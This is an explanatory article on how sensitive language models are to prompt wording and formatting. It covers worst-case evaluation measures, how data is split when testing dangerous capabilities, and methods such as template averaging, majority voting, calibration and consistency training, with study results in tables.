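The shop is in the last row. Its customers never see the template, so it gains nothing from knowing how well 99 other templates would do. A company that offers a general chatbot is in the first two rows. It should include typos and awkward phrasing in its test prompts, because tidy paraphrases from a language model would make the chatbot look more reliable than it is.

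"Worst case" can mean either the accuracy of the worst single template or the share of questions that the model gets right under every template. Thakur and colleagues used the second measure, which is much harsher. It may matter more to a user who relies on a single answer to a medical question. A report should state which measure it uses and how many prompts it covers, because both figures fall as the number of prompts grows.

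Official guidance is similar. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It is a statement of practice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The statement builds on a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which invited comments until March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

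### Tests for dangerous capabilities

For a dangerous capability, such as helping an attacker break into computers, the worst case is the highest score any prompt gets, because someone misusing the model can try many prompts and keep the one that works. An evaluator who tries only one prompt, and happens to choose a bad one, may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

The rhyming task is harmless, but it shows how large this error can be. Suppose an evaluator treated a score of 50% as cause for concern. Falcon scored 74% with its best template but averaged only 17% across all templates, so at most about a third of them can have reached 50%. An evaluator who picked one at random would probably have reported no cause for concern.

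The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that testing a model with a poorly suited prompt reveals little about what it could do with a suitable one. It therefore allows different prompts for different models when the goal is to measure each model's capabilities, as long as the scoring rules stay the same. It also advises evaluators to read the transcripts, because a low score may come from a refusal, a misread instruction or a formatting error.

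Searching for a better prompt creates the opposite risk, since the highest of many scores is inflated. The network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work. It recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- an exploratory set of perhaps two to five questions, for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set with 70% to 80% of the questions, for improving the prompt and settings
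- an evaluation set with the remaining 20% to 30%, which evaluators don't look at until the tuning is finished

The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of a set usually matters more. A quarter of 200 questions gives an evaluation set of 50, and a score of 50% on that set would have a 95% interval of about ±14 points. That is wide for a safety decision, so an evaluator with few questions might want to tune on a smaller share of them and keep more for evaluation.

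Fresh questions remove the upward bias from the search, but the result still isn't an upper limit, because someone else may find a better prompt later. A high score on fresh questions is good evidence that a model has a capability, whereas a low score only shows that the evaluator's prompts did not bring it out. The network's document doesn't cover deliberate attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which need separate tests.

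### Averaging, voting and calibration

The other response is to make the system's answers depend less on the prompt. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (*When Punctuation Matters*, 2025) compared several ways of doing this on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks, using eight open models with about 1 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the separators, spacing, capitals and option labels, much as Sclar and colleagues had done. For each task, they measured each method's spread in accuracy over 10 formats and compared it with that of an ordinary prompt with two worked examples.

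| Method | What it requires | Models with a significantly lower spread | Accuracy compared with the ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over templates | Answer probabilities and one run per template | 4 of 8 | Lower |
| Batch calibration | Answer probabilities and a batch of unlabelled inputs | 6 of 8 | Higher |
| Fine-tuning on varied formats | Labelled examples and access to the weights | 1 of 8 | Much higher |

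Averaging over templates means running the same input through N templates and choosing the answer with the highest mean probability:

mean P(y) = (P(y | template 1) + … + P(y | template N)) / N

The cost is proportional to N, so with five templates the shop would pay for five calls per review. Accuracy fell because a single bad template can distort the mean. Suppose four templates give "negative" a probability of 60% and the fifth gives it 5%. The mean is 49%, so the system answers "positive", although "negative" is the more likely label under four of the five templates.

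A majority vote avoids this problem, and it works with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. Seleznyov and colleagues tried it on 10 of the tasks with two larger models. The spread fell in 19 of the 20 combinations of task and model, with the average dropping from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each model, so a developer who votes over templates should expect more stable results but not many more correct ones.

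Batch calibration closely resembles the correction that Yang and colleagues used when choosing prompts without labels. It takes almost no compute and reduced the spread most, but it works only for tasks with a fixed set of answers and can also fail when one class is rare. Seleznyov and colleagues tested this weakness by removing examples until one class made up 90% of each task. On average, calibration ranked above the ordinary prompt on the original data but below it after this change.

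Prompt sensitivity also depends on how the system reads off the answer. With Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation in accuracy across formats averaged about 16 points when the model wrote its answer and the program looked for an exact match, and about 1.5 points when the program compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. Accuracy varied more for all eight models when they wrote their answers. Some of that variation probably comes from correct answers marked wrong because they were in an unexpected form, so a developer should rule this out before using an ensemble.

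### Extra reasoning before the answer

A model that works through a problem step by step might recover from an awkward prompt. Romanou and colleagues tested this in Brittlebench by giving Claude Opus 4.5 prompts with typos, missing small words or extra spaces. Reasoning corrected about 2.4 wrong answers for every right answer it spoiled, although it helped little on some benchmarks.

It did much less for robustness, cutting the average loss from these edits by only 0.4 points. The researchers ran each condition only once, so variation between runs could account for a difference this small. GPT-5, as a judge, also rated the reasoning as worse when the question contained edits, and worse reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. Edits to a question can evidently disrupt the reasoning that was supposed to compensate for them. These results are for one model, and newer ones may differ.

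### Training on varied templates

Training could remove the sensitivity from the model itself, without extra calls later. Seleznyov and colleagues tried this by showing models each training example in several formats. They used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Accuracy rose a lot, as it usually does after training on labelled examples, but the spread across formats fell significantly in only one model and rose in another. When the training data came from a different source than the test tasks, accuracy dropped below that of the ordinary prompt.

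Sadrieh investigated why simple mixing does so little for stability. During training, each template produces a gradient, which specifies how every weight should change to make the correct answer more likely. For 57% of the weights in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, at least two templates' gradients had opposite directions. Averaging the gradients cancelled about a fifth of their size.

Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, resolves these conflicts in three steps:

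1. Drop the smallest fifth of the gradient values.
2. For each weight, determine which direction prevails among the templates.
3. Average only the values that point in that direction.

If three templates give changes of +0.5, +0.4 and −0.6 to a weight, the ordinary average is +0.1. Prompt-TIES drops the −0.6 and averages the other two to get +0.45.

Sadrieh trained four models on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 others with tasks that had not appeared in training. The main score was the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. In the two smallest models, Prompt-TIES and a close variant roughly halved the variation between templates on individual examples, but accuracy was somewhat lower in one of those models. The advantage disappeared in the two models with 8 billion parameters, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA to save computing power. The difference may come from LoRA or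 from model size, though Sadrieh suspects LoRA.

Shuffling all the templates together gave the highest accuracy in three of the four models. Like the results of Seleznyov and colleagues, this suggests that varied training data helps raise accuracy but does not reliably make a model stable. After training, the gap between the best and worst templates was still a third to a half or more of the average score.

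### Training a model to agree with itself

All of these training methods need labels. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) replaces the labels with the model's own majority answer. The method runs each unlabelled input through 4 to 15 templates and skips the input if no answer comes from more than half of them. Otherwise, it trains the model to give the majority answer under every template. Where the model gave a different answer or was less confident in the majority one, training also moves its probabilities towards those from the templates under which it was most confident in the majority answer.

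On 11 datasets, this raised the chance that two random templates agree from 67% to 78% on average for a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Average F1 rose by 8.9 points, and the improvements extended to templates not used in training. Most of the benefit came from the majority answers, since training on them without the second step raised F1 by 8.4 points.

The averages conceal large differences between datasets:

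| Dataset | Agreement before | Agreement after | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze | 85% | 97% | 85 | 96 |
| HellaSwag | 51% | 77% | 35 | 70 |
| CB | 47% | 50% | 32 | 32 |
| WSC | 74% | 75% | 42 | 42 |
| WiC | 85% | 87% | 11 | 10 |

On the last three datasets, the templates agreed slightly more often after training, but F1 stayed about the same or fell. The model was already weak on these tasks, so the majority answer it was trained on was often wrong. WiC is the clearest case. Its templates agreed on 87% of inputs, which by itself would suggest that WiC was one of the model's better tasks, but its F1 was 10.

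The same thing happens with single examples. Sadrieh picked six questions on which a model's answers had varied most between templates. The model trained with Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. To avoid rewarding consistently wrong answers, Sadrieh left examples with very low scores out of the main measure of variation.

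Hejabi and colleagues' method still used some labels, because they chose which version of the trained model to keep by its F1 on labelled validation examples. If the shop trained a model this way on its own reviews, the model's answers would probably agree more often across templates. But if the model misread sarcasm under four out of five templates, the training would teach it to misread sarcasm under the fifth as well.
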